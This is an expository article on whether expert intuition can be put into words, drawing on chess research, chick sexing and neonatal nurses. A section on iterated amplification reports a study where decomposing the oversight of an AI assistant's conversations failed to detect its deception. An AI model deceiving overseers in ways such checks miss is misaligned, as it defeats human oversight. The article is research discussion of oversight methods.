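# Whether expert intuition can be put into words: the evidence from research on expertise

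## What it means to articulate an intuition

Expert intuition is the ability of experienced people to make good judgments about a situation within seconds, often without being able to say how. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, first in chess players and later in firefighters, nurses, clinicians and other professionals. Much of this research concerns whether anyone, including the expert, can put into words what such a judgment is based on.

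The standard example comes from chess. At the London Chess Classic in 2009, the nineteen-year-old Magnus Carlsen beat Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, with several moves that the grandmasters in the commentary room had not considered but realised were perfect once they saw them on the board. Carlsen's explanation, in Time's *A Bold Opening for Chess Player Magnus Carlsen*, was that "sometimes a move just feels right." Viswanathan Anand, five times world champion, said in an interview for Conversations with Tyler (2023) that in his early play he would very often find the correct move, but didn't really know the reason if someone pressed him for it.

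An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the cues that produced it. A cue is a feature of the situation that indicates what is going on or what to do, such as the strain in a familiar voice on the phone. People learn cues through feedback on their earlier judgments. An intuition can be wrong under this definition, which also covers a beginner's wild hunch.

Chess also has an unusually good measure of expertise. A player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. A player rated D points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half, so a lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 0.76. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) point out that such standardised measures are rare. In most of the occupations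 that Klein and like-minded researchers study, people count as experts if their colleagues regard them as experts. Because an Elo rating depends only on results, a player can earn a high one without being able to explain any of their moves.

### Intuition as recognition

The most influential account of expert intuition comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found the study of chess expertise. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Simon (1992) wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On his account, a cue in the situation leads the expert to something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. A doctor notices certain symptoms, and they bring to mind a diagnosis or a test that would settle it. The diagnosis then brings to mind the likely course of the illness and its treatments. Simon compares such a memory to an indexed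 encyclopedia. For a chess master, many of the entries are familiar groups of pieces, which psychologists call chunks.

The comparison helps to show which part of recognition we can't put into words. When we recognise a friend, we know that we have done so, and everything we know about them becomes available to us. But we don't know which features of the face we recognised, and we can't describe them well enough for a stranger to pick out the same person. We can therefore report the entry but not the index that led us to it. Similarly, Carlsen can name his move without knowing what on the board brought it to mind.

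Simon defined intuition as recognition to take the mystery out of it. He had a practical reason for confidence, since programmers can imitate recognition with rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", and whoever writes such a rule has to state the condition. Kahneman and Klein accept his definition and say explicitly that an intuition is skilled only if there are valid cues that someone could in principle specify, even if the expert cannot. This is more an assumption than a finding. Their own example is a small child who uses valid cues to tell dogs from cats, but they do not list the cues. Some philosophers hold that every skill includes tacit knowledge that its owner can never fully state.

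Evidence from reading supports Simon's side by showing that a judgment can rest on separate cues while seeming to have no parts. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, draws on experiments in which people read a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then saw a single word. They often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". Practised readers feel that they take in a word at a glance, but they were evidently turning letters into sounds on the way. Horsey extends the point to experts who sort chicks or identify distant birds, but only by analogy. Unlike letters, which are separate units by design, the cues in a chess position may not be separate.

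### Five senses of "can be articulated"

People who disagree about whether an intuition "can be articulated" are often answering different questions. At least five questions are worth distinguishing, and each has its own test.

- (a) Unaided report: the expert can state the true causes of the judgment without help. Test: does the expert's answer match what actually drove the judgment?
- (b) Interview: a skilled interviewer can draw the causes out. Test: does questioning about particular past cases turn up cues that the expert did not volunteer and that hold up elsewhere?
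- (c) Analysis: an analyst can recover a rule from the expert's decisions. Test: does the rule predict the expert's next decisions, mistakes included?
- (d) Teaching: the statement is enough to teach a novice. Test: does a beginner who receives the statement, and nothing else, come to judge as the expert does?
- (e) Decomposition: people who lack the experience could reach the same judgment by answering explicit subquestions. Test: do they reach it?

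By definition, an expert making an intuitive judgment is unaware of the cues, so (a) is impossible at that moment. The expert may still be able to work out the cues later, and the definition does not cover the other four.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care are a case where (a) fails but (b) holds. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter of nurses who could spot life-threatening infections in newborns before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they did it. The researchers then took them through specific incidents and drew out a range of cues, some of them new to the nursing and medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, also used interviews to bring out knowledge that nursing texts of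 the time lacked, in this case about necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns. In a follow-up to the infection study, researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a course for new staff, which spread widely. The case is strong evidence for (b) but only suggestive for (d), because Kahneman and Klein give no figures on how well the course's students went on to detect infections.

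Chick sexing provides a better test of (d). Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, and professional sexers do this at about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each bird for around half a second. Horsey reports that sexers say they often have no idea how they decide. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of 18 pictures of chick genitals, on and off, for almost two decades without finding the difference between the sexes. The pair then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead, whose contour was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed with this rule when they showed it to him in a sketch.

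They then put the rule on one page, which took about a minute to read, and gave it to people who had never sexed a chick. Accuracy on the 18 pictures rose from 60.5% to 84%. People who took the test twice without the page got slightly worse, and five professionals averaged 72%. The pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. Before instruction, how hard novices found each picture correlated only 0.21 with how hard professionals found it; afterwards the correlation was 0.82. The rule reproduced much of what the experts did, including their errors, as (c) requires.

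This result has limits. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live bird can press on the bump to bring out its shape. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job, which also requires manual skill. The sexers estimated that they needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and then years more to learn the very rare types, for which the simple rule may not work. So (c) and (d) hold for most chicks but are unproven for the rest. The failure of (a) was also less complete than the legend suggests. The sexers knew that they were looking at the bump, and some of them called males "round" and females "pointy", but none recalled ever having a simple diagram.

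A rule can also pass test (c) without describing how the expert reached the judgment. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein recount, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. An office clerk could apply the formula, and on new cases it was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. But this doesn't show that the clinicians were multiplying eleven test scores by fixed weights and adding them up, and a clinician who denied doing so could be right.

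### Cause, justification and check

Goldberg's formulas raise a difficulty that affects every statement an expert makes about a judgment. "Why did you play that?" can be a request for the reason that caused the judgment, a justification found afterwards, or a check that the judgment is correct, and an answer that meets one of these requests may not meet the others.

The grandmasters watching Carlsen's game against Kramnik are a clear example of justification alone. They could see that his moves were excellent once he had made them, and presumably could say why, but they had not found the moves themselves. Carlsen may not have used those reasons to find them either. When a player explains his own move after the game, he may also be justifying it after the fact, though he is more likely than the commentators to mistake his explanation for a memory. This is why researchers who interview experts,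 as Kahneman and Klein note, do not take the experts' explanations of their own decisions at face value, but draw inferences from them.

Carlsen distinguishes why he chose a move from whether the move is good. In Business Insider's *Chess champion Magnus Carlsen told us how he decides*, he says that he will suddenly make a move and not know why, but that when the move is bad he immediately sees what is wrong with it. In a profile that Chess Daily News reposted in 2014, he says that he usually knows his move after ten seconds and that "the rest is double checking", though he may take half an hour. Checking a move in this way doesn't require knowing what prompted it, only working out what the opponent can do in reply.

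An account of a single decision can mix its justification with its cause. Anand said on Conversations with Tyler that he spent 25 minutes of a 2013 game against Levon Aronian trying to recall his preparation. A variation with a knight on a particular square flashed into his mind, but he could not connect it to anything. This prompted him to search, and after ruling out the other moves one by one, he arrived at a bishop move that looked better the longer he examined it. His account provides a good check on the move and describes part of what caused it, but does not explain where the flash came from.

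People can often check a judgment they could never have made themselves. According to Kahneman and Klein, chess players such as Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters could not see on their own, but could see were right once someone led them through the reasoning. Similarly, few people can quickly name the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but nearly everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Birdwatchers can identify a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz", without being able to list the features, but they generally want objective confirmation before they trust the result. Horsey describes a wading bird that looked so unfamiliar that a crowd gathered to see it. When it eventually landed close by, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

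When a judgment can be checked easily and reliably, it matters much less whether the expert can say what caused it. Being unable to say becomes a problem when the check is slow or missing, as it is for a nurse who must act before the blood test comes back, or for anyone choosing between plans whose results will take ten years to appear.

### Question trees and iterated amplification

Decomposition, sense (e), has become important in AI research because of cases like these. A question tree repeatedly splits a hard question into subquestions, until someone who sees only one part can answer it briefly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this idea in a training method called iterated amplification. A person receives a question, poses subquestions to copies of an AI model, and combines the replies into an answer, which the model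 then learns to predict. At first the model's replies are useless and the person does all the work, but as it improves, the person can rely on it for harder subquestions, and each round gives it a slightly better answer to learn from. The paper's worked example compares two designs for a city's transit system. The comparison splits into usefulness, cost and risk; cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption; and construction cost splits into finding comparable projects and asking how this one differs. A comment on the forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* explains a related idealisation called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person can consult copies of the same person, who can consult further copies in turn.

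The method is for tasks that no person can perform or judge alone and that lack a quick outside measure of success. Christiano and colleagues observe that if there were such a measure, one could train the AI on it directly and nobody would need the tree. Without one, the tree's answer has to stand in for the truth, which is why (e) matters. If good judgment on some matter depends on cues that people pick up only through years of feedback, and no subquestion covers those cues, the tree's answer will leave them out. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the advantage of advanced AI over people probably lies less in computation than in facts about the world that people have not learned, which is a reason to expect this problem with such systems in particular. It is much less clear how to divide up what someone else has learned from experience than how to divide up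 a long calculation.

The evidence is thin. Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They state that the results do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment with a related technique, which hands out subtasks to help judge an AI assistant's conversations. The technique helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception, because the subtasks identified what a conversation was about but left out the question of whether the assistant was behaving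 suspiciously.

The trained model does not have to work through the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may find shortcuts and treat a problem as a whole, much as an expert does. But it learns those shortcuts by matching the tree's answers, so if the tree misses a cue, training won't correct the model for missing it too.

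## How much of a chess move is found by reasoning

Chess players do a lot of explicit reasoning, such as "If I take, he takes back, and then I give check," which is easy to say aloud and for someone else to verify. If such reasoning produced a master's moves, a record of it would contain most of what the master knows, and chess intuition would need no special explanation.

Between 1938 and 1943 Adriaan de Groot, a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player, collected such records from some of the best players in the world. His dissertation appeared in Dutch in 1946, and most psychologists know it from the English translation, *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978).

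### De Groot's experiments

De Groot set up an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked the player to choose a move as if in a tournament, saying every thought aloud. The record is called a think-aloud protocol. He had no tape recorder and wrote everything down by hand, so players had to name each move and square instead of muttering "he takes, I take". Most said this slowed their thinking. Max Euwe, a former world champion, felt his protocol gave a fair picture of how he thought in real games. Salo Flohr, another grandmaster, found it hard to put his thoughts into words and tended to fall silent.

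Six grandmasters took part, including Euwe and Alexander Alekhine, who had also been world champion. The others were four masters, two women's champions of the Netherlands, five "experts" from the top class of Amsterdam club chess, and five weaker club players. Arpad Elo, who devised the rating system, later estimated that the grandmasters had ratings between 2560 and 2690 in their best years. De Groot used 34 positions but gave most of them to only one player. His main comparisons come from position A, which he gave to 19 players.

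In position A, White can win by capturing a knight in the centre with a bishop. Black can take the bishop in three ways. Taking with the other knight loses a piece, and taking with a bishop loses a rook for a knight. Taking with a pawn avoids immediate loss, but leaves Black's remaining knight unable to move and White with the better game. The grandmasters needed only this analysis to play the capture, although a full proof that White wins requires looking much further ahead.

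The protocols had a similar structure. In the first phase, the player takes in the position, noting threats and possible plans without calculating much. The player then investigates particular moves, dropping some and coming back to others. In the final phase, the player settles on one move and often rechecks the reasons for it. De Groot thought the first phase was partly a product of the experiment, since in a real game players have built up the position themselves.

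He called the pattern in the middle progressive deepening. In position A, for example, a player might consider the bishop capture, see that recapturing with the knight loses a piece for Black, and then look at a quieter move that achieves nothing. The player then returns to the capture and checks the recapture with the bishop. On a third visit, the player follows the recapture with the pawn several moves further. Each return to the capture extends the analysis, using what the player found earlier.

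The stronger players in de Groot's study chose better moves, as he had expected, but, contrary to his prediction, did not calculate further ahead. Gobet (1998) reports in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* that de Groot's grandmasters and experts hardly differed in how many positions they examined or how deeply they looked, and that even grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 possible continuations. The grandmasters oriented themselves faster and decided sooner. The psychologist Neil Charness later re-analysed the data and found that they also generated more candidate moves per minute.

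The grandmasters might have searched further if they had cared as much as they did in tournaments. De Groot says that the positions did not challenge them enough to bring out the effort of a tournament game, and that they rarely concentrated for more than five to ten minutes. Alekhine ended one protocol by naming the move he would play if he were short of time. Some of the weaker players, by contrast, treated the session as an examination.

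### What a protocol leaves out

A protocol shows which moves the player examined and in what order, which replies the player expected, and what the player thought of the resulting positions. Another player can check every step on a board. The protocol shows much less about why the player examined those moves.

De Groot reports that in Position A, the difficulty for most of the less prominent players was seriously considering a move that gives up a strong attacking bishop for a knight, not the depth of the calculation. Many of the weaker players never mention the capture in their protocols, whereas a grandmaster's protocol begins with the move already there. The weaker players could presumably have followed the three short lines that justify the capture if someone had pointed it out to them.

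Players sometimes give a reason for considering a move. A player might remark that Black's bishop has only one defender, a knight that White can capture, and then consider capturing the knight. The remark explains why the player considered that move, but not why the player singled out that feature from the dozens in a middlegame position. A fluent protocol doesn't necessarily reveal more. Savielly Tartakower, a grandmaster and chess journalist, began one protocol with phrases that were fit to print, but De Groot could learn little from them about how he was solving the problem.

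### Repeating the study

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet complained in 2008 that other researchers often misreport De Groot's result, citing it as evidence that experts and novices search in the same way. De Groot mainly compared grandmasters with strong club players. Even his weakest participants played regularly, so his study provides no evidence about novices.

Gobet had already tested a wider range of players. He gave position A to 48 Swiss men, twelve at each of four levels, and let them think aloud for up to 30 minutes. In the averages below, a candidate move is one the player could make immediately and mentions as a possibility. A ply is one move by one side, so a move and its reply make two plies.

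| Level (Elo rating) | Candidate moves | Positions examined | Mean depth (plies) | First phase (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200–2450) | 3.2 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Experts (2000–2200) | 4.8 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 6.5 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Class B (1600–1800) | 4.8 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

Masters looked about two plies deeper on average than class B players, a statistically reliable difference that De Groot had not found, but a small one for players several hundred rating points apart. Neither the number of positions examined nor the depth of each player's longest line differed reliably between levels. Masters were more selective, considering about half as many candidate moves as class A players. They were also more likely to return at once to the move they had just been examining than to jump to another. Adjacent skill levels did not differ reliably, except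 that class B players took longer than class A players to orient themselves.

In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) repeated the think-aloud procedure with six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players, on two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts and class A players, and everyone searched substantially faster than players in the earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still concluded that their findings supported De Groot's overall view.

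Position A may be too easy to show differences in search. According to Gobet, a player who can evaluate the final positions correctly needs to look no more than nine plies ahead to see that White is winning. Campitelli and Gobet, in *Adaptive Expert Decision Making* (2004), gave players more complex positions and found that skill had a strong effect on the depth of search, its speed and the number of positions examined. But stronger players don't always search more, even in tactical positions. In a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma, masters examined 52 positions on average, whereas an international master and a grandmaster examined 23 and looked less far ahead. Very strong players seem able to search a great deal when a position requires it and to stop early otherwise.

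### Taking away the time to think

Two accounts of chess skill grew out of these findings. Simon and his colleagues held that a master recognises familiar patterns and so has only a few moves to examine. Dennis Holding, a psychologist, argued in the 1980s that they had exaggerated the role of patterns and that strong players are better mainly because they search more, evaluate positions better and know more about chess. Both sides accepted that players recognise patterns and look ahead, but disagreed about which matters more.

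Researchers have tried to settle this by studying games in which players have little time. Recognition is fast and search is slow, so less time should mostly reduce search. If masters still play well, they must be finding most of their moves by recognition.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, applied this argument to Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player. Kasparov had played several matches against national teams, facing four to eight strong opponents at once, which left him little time for each move. Gobet and Simon judged that he played only slightly below his tournament strength, and concluded that recognition contributes much more to skill at this level than looking ahead does.

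It is debatable whether Kasparov lost only a little strength when he played several games at once. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, cite a critic's figures of 2750 for his normal rating and 2646 for his simultaneous play. Under Elo's formula, a player rated 104 points higher is expected to score about 65%, which is a clear advantage. The drop would have put him at around tenth in the world at the time. But 2646 is still a very high rating, and it is hard to see how he could have reached it if his strength had depended mostly on long calculation.

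Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected in 2003 that Gobet and Simon had not reported how much Kasparov's results varied. They produced better data by using a chess program to count the blunders that top grandmasters made at different speeds. They generally defined a blunder as a move at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, at about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, at less than 30 seconds. They made 7.63 in blindfold games, where they could not see the position and played at about the same pace as in rapid games. Chabris and Hearst considered the loss from faster play substantial and thought that the argument over which process dominates might be fruitless.

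Gobet, their critic in this exchange, supplied the missing information about Kasparov in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. When four more matches were included, Kasparov's median performance was 2682, with an interquartile range of about 200 points, so the size of his loss is quite uncertain. Gobet also pointed out that blunders rose by 36.5% in rapid chess, an increase of fewer than two per 1,000 moves, although players had less than a sixth of the time. He argued that such a large cut in time should have done more damage if search were the key to skill.

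This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of positions grows very quickly with each extra ply. If a player considers three possibilities at every step, examining a sixth as many positions reduces the depth of search by less than two plies. Even a player who relied entirely on search might therefore lose only a little strength. Gobet also argues, more convincingly, that nobody can say whether the increase is large without knowing how often weaker players blunder or having a theory that predicts a number.

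Counting only large blunders also misses many of the small errors that decide games between grandmasters. Vidulich and Tsang therefore added up errors of every size in 104 pairs of games from two tournaments in Wijk aan Zee. The same 20 grandmasters had played each other both at a normal pace, averaging three minutes per move, and in blitz games, averaging 7.5 seconds. Their average loss per move rose from 0.20 of a pawn in the slower games to 0.38 in blitz, about the same as the 0.39 given away by the losing side in the slower games. Of the 20 players, 18 did worse in blitz. Even players with exceptional intuition therefore play much better when they have time to think.

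Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, reasoned that if fast processes account for much of the difference between players, then the best players in slow chess should also be the best in blitz. Even if everyone plays worse in blitz, the order of players stays much the same. According to Vidulich and Tsang, players' ranks in the blitz tournaments Burns studied accounted for between 64% and 81% of the variance in their ranks by ordinary rating.

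These results are compatible because they concern different questions. The error counts show that grandmasters need time to calculate to play at their usual level. Burns's results suggest that much of the difference between grandmasters and weaker players comes from something other than calculation. Calculation may still explain some of it, because blitz leaves time for search. Strong players in five-minute games sometimes spend more than a minute and a half on a single move, and they may also calculate faster than their opponents.

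Some evidence from outside chess favours search. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), who modelled people's choices in simpler two-player games and found that experts generally plan further ahead than non-experts. Pattern recognition may still play a role, because someone who recognises good moves quickly can also follow them further ahead.

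### What masters see in five seconds

Researchers can study recognition more directly by leaving players almost no time for anything else. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, showed 63 players 56 positions for five seconds each. The weakest players were rated just above 2000, and seventeen were world-class players rated 2600 or more, including one above 2800. After each position disappeared, players judged it on a seven-point scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to one for White. The researchers compared these answers with a chess program's evaluations.

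Stronger players were more accurate, and they did not take longer to answer. The average error was 1.58 points on the scale for the weakest group and 1.17 for the world-class group, and rating accounted for 44% of the variance in error between players. Earlier studies that asked players what they had been thinking suggest that players search very little in the first five seconds, so most of this advantage probably comes from recognition.

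The absolute numbers are less impressive. The positions were spread evenly over the seven points of the scale, so a person who answered "equal" every time would have had an average error of 1.71. The weakest group, who were strong players by ordinary standards, did only slightly better. Even the world-class players were off by more than a point on average. Top players can learn something valuable about a position at a glance, but they still have a lot to find out.

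The figure of 44% describes how closely accuracy followed rating in a group with a wide range of ratings, not how much of chess skill is intuition. The players were also judging which side was better, not choosing a move. Chassy and colleagues chose this task because evaluating a position requires a grasp of the whole board, whereas a player can sometimes find a good move by looking at one corner.

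Chassy and colleagues also considered the objection that players might have used explicit criteria, such as counting pieces and comparing the safety of the two kings. Counting up to 24 pieces one by one would take more than five seconds, and chess manuals don't explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. Players did worse on crowded positions, with an average error of 1.50 compared with 1.31 on simpler ones. This suggests that they build their impression from parts, even though they experience it as a single judgment. Chassy and colleagues conclude that recognition and search nearly always alternate while a player works on a problem.

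### Knowing when to think

Players also have to decide whether to calculate at all in a given position. Russek and colleagues studied this decision in about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For every position, they compared the move that the chess program Stockfish rated best after searching one ply ahead with the move it rated best after searching 15 plies ahead. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in winning chances between the two moves, which was zero when both searches picked the same move.

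Players spent longer on positions where thinking helped more. In games with ten minutes per player, they took about 6.7 seconds more when deeper search improved the winning chances by 0.4 than when it made no difference. This relationship was modestly stronger in better players.

This ability is surprising because players can't know what a calculation will reveal before they do it. Russek and colleagues built a second measure that replaced the actual benefit with an expected benefit, based on how uncertain the values of the leading moves were. It predicted thinking time better than the first measure. It did so even in positions where deeper search confirmed the original move, so players were spending time on positions where a better move seemed possible. The study doesn't show how players sense that possibility, and a transcript of their calculation would begin only after they had sensed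 it.

Longer thought nevertheless tends to go with worse moves. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games between professionals rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often know by heart, and checked whether each later move matched Stockfish's top move. They compared moves by the same player in the same game.

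In classical chess, players were 1.8 percentage points less likely to play the best move for each extra minute they thought. In blitz, where a typical player started with three minutes, they were about nine points less likely to play it for each extra ten seconds. These figures allow for the time left on the clock, the number of positions the program had to examine, and how much better the best move was than the second best. The pattern held across all thinking times, so it did not come just from a few obvious moves that everyone plays instantly.

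LMU's *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from Sunde's university in Munich, quotes him as saying that at a given level of measurable difficulty, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions." This doesn't mean that players should think less. A player might find the best move in easy positions 80% of the time, whether she moves at a glance or thinks longer. In hard positions, she might find it 30% of the time at a glance and 45% of the time after ten minutes. If she moves quickly in the easy positions and thinks in the hard ones, her quick moves will be right 80% of the time and her slow moves only 45%, even though thinking improved her play in the hard positions.

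Sunde and colleagues try to remove this effect by controlling for difficulty, but they can measure only how hard a position is for a computer, and a position that is easy for Stockfish can baffle a person. They recognise this, and suggest that long thinking times reflect how hard the player finds the position. They also used Maia, a program that predicts human moves from patterns on the board without looking ahead. Players did better in positions where Maia's predicted move was close to the best move. This suggests that a position is hard for a person partly because the best move doesn't look right.

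Moves made under time pressure provide a better test. Vidulich and Tsang examined errors from move 21 onwards in eleven world championship matches, in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. Moves played in under a minute usually had a lower average error than slower ones, as Sunde and colleagues would predict. But in moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline, errors in fast moves rose sharply. After move 40, players received more time, slowed down and made fewer errors.

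The champions played well when they chose to move fast, but badly when they were short of time and had to. This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because players may run short of time in games that were already difficult. But it fits with other evidence that thinking helps, including a laboratory study in which players improved on their first idea when they had five minutes.

### What comes before the search

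A typical chess position has far more legal moves than a master mentions. The crowded positions that Chassy and colleagues used had 40 on average. The Swiss masters in Gobet's study named about three candidates in position A. If position A had a similar number of legal moves, the masters left more than nine-tenths of them unmentioned. Some players may have considered a few of these silently, but they can't have worked through them all in the 1.1 minutes they spent on the first phase.

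The same selection happens again within each line. A player who imagines making a capture has to decide which replies to examine, and then which answers to those replies. Gobet describes a computer model called SEARCH, in which familiar patterns suggest moves at every step. In a version of about grandmaster strength, 62% of the moves came from templates (large patterns with slots for details that vary), 23% from smaller chunks, and 15% from general rules of thumb. The model shows how a line that a player can recite in full could depend throughout on choices the player can't explain. The percentages aren't evidence about people, because Gobet designed the program around recognition.

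In the Swiss data, rating accounted for 29.2% of the variance in the quality of players' moves, and still accounted for 17.6% after Gobet removed the effects of how many positions they examined and how deeply they looked. So the amount of search that players reported explains less than half of the link between rating and good moves in this position. The rest may include recognition, better judgment of the positions at the end of each line, and calculation that players did not mention. These figures come from one position and 48 players, so they could easily differ elsewhere, and Campitelli and Gobet's results suggest that search would matter more in complex positions.

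Unaided report works fairly well for the lines that a master calculates, but badly for how the master chooses what to calculate and judges that a line has gone far enough. The longest line in the Swiss study came from a class A player and ran to 23 plies, while the longest by any master was 14. Gobet suggests that the player could not evaluate the positions he was reaching and had to keep going until he arrived at an endgame simple enough to judge.

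## The patterns that chess experts store

If masters think of good moves before they calculate, something about the position must bring those moves to mind. De Groot looked for it with a memory test. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, took it away, and asked them to rebuild it on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), De Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly on average after two to five seconds. His weakest player, about class A strength, placed barely half correctly.

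When researchers scatter the same pieces over the board at random, masters lose nearly all of their advantage, so it doesn't come from a better memory in general. Simon and the psychologist William Chase explained both results with chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as single items. People can hold only a few items in short-term memory at once, but if a master holds about five chunks of four or five pieces each, that is enough for 20 pieces or more. A random board contains few familiar groups, so the master has to remember individual pieces like everyone else.

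### Chase and Simon's experiment

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) wanted to find where one chunk ends and the next begins. They thought players took in the board too quickly to describe accurately how they did it, so they timed players' hand movements instead of asking them questions. They tested a master, a class A player and a beginner on two tasks.

In the copying task, the player had a position on a board to the left and an empty board in front. The player copied the position as fast as possible and could look back at the original freely, while a video camera recorded every glance and placement. Chase and Simon assumed that players would take in one chunk per glance. In the recall task, the player saw the position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. After any mistake in a real position, the player cleared the board and tried again with another five-second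 look.

The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt on middlegame positions, which had about 25 pieces, while the class A player placed about eight and the beginner about four. In endgames, with 12 to 15 pieces, they placed about eight, seven and four. On random boards, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the stronger players had no advantage.

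The master's 16 pieces were well below the 23 or 24 that De Groot's masters typically placed. The master complained that some positions looked "unreasonable", and that he couldn't get the sense of a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon therefore tried nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, none of them mid-exchange. The master now scored 81%, the class A player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised four of the nine positions within a second, but he remembered these hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so he wasn't simply recalling games he knew.

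De Groot calculated that a person could get more than 44% right by always setting out the "average" position from master games, whatever position was shown, which makes the class A player's 49% less impressive. But he also found that knowing where pieces usually stand does not explain the masters' lead.

### Where one chunk ends

In the copying task, players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance. When they looked back at the original between pieces, the average pause ranged from 2.8 seconds for the master to 3.5 for the beginner. Chase and Simon applied the two-second boundary to the recall task, in which there were no glances to observe. They counted consecutive pieces placed within two seconds of each other as part of the same chunk, and a longer pause as the start of a new one.

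To check that this boundary was meaningful, they examined how each piece related to the one the player had placed just before it. They recorded five relations: one piece attacks the other, defends it, stands on a neighbouring square, has the same colour, or is of the same type. The table shows how often three kinds of pair occurred in real positions. The last column shows how often each would occur if players placed pieces in random order.

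| Successive pieces | Same glance | Pause under 2 s | New glance | Pause over 2 s | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 2.8% | 3.1% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Neighbouring pawns, one defending the other | 23.0% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Pawns side by side | 16.4% | 21.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Pieces that players placed in quick succession from memory were related in much the same way as pieces they copied from a single glance. A piece placed after a long pause was barely more related to the previous one than a randomly chosen piece would be. Dividing the pieces by glances or by pauses therefore produces similar groups, which is good evidence that the groups exist in players' minds.

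The pattern of relations was nearly the same for all three players, with correlations above 0.9. As far as these five relations can show, the master grouped pieces by much the same principles as the beginner, but his groups were larger. The first chunk he recalled from a middlegame position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner.

Chase and Simon found 77 of the master's chunks, each with two or more pieces, in 14 positions. Sixty were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, a castled king with the pawns in front of it, and clusters of pieces of one colour, such as a pair of connected rooks. Some chunks were more abstract. The master often grouped pieces that were converging on the enemy king from different parts of the board, even when they had no direct relation to each other.

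The master recalled more chunks than the other two players, averaging 7.7 per middlegame position compared with their 5.7 and 5.3. If everyone has the same short-term memory, he should have recalled about as many chunks as they did, only larger ones. Chase and Simon suggested that he might be organising chunks into larger units, or working out where some of the pieces ought to be.

### How many patterns a master knows

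Simon and Kevin Gilmartin built a computer program, MAPP, to find out how many chunks a master would need. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program started from a noticeable piece and used a series of tests to sort the cluster around it towards one of the patterns in memory. If the cluster matched a pattern, the program stored the pattern's label. It repeated this with other noticeable pieces until none were left or it had seven labels. To rebuild the position, it converted each label back into pieces and squares.

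MAPP recalled more than a class A player but less than a master. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results to a master's level of recall and estimated that a master stores between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. People usually quote 50,000, which is similar to the number of words a college-educated person knows.

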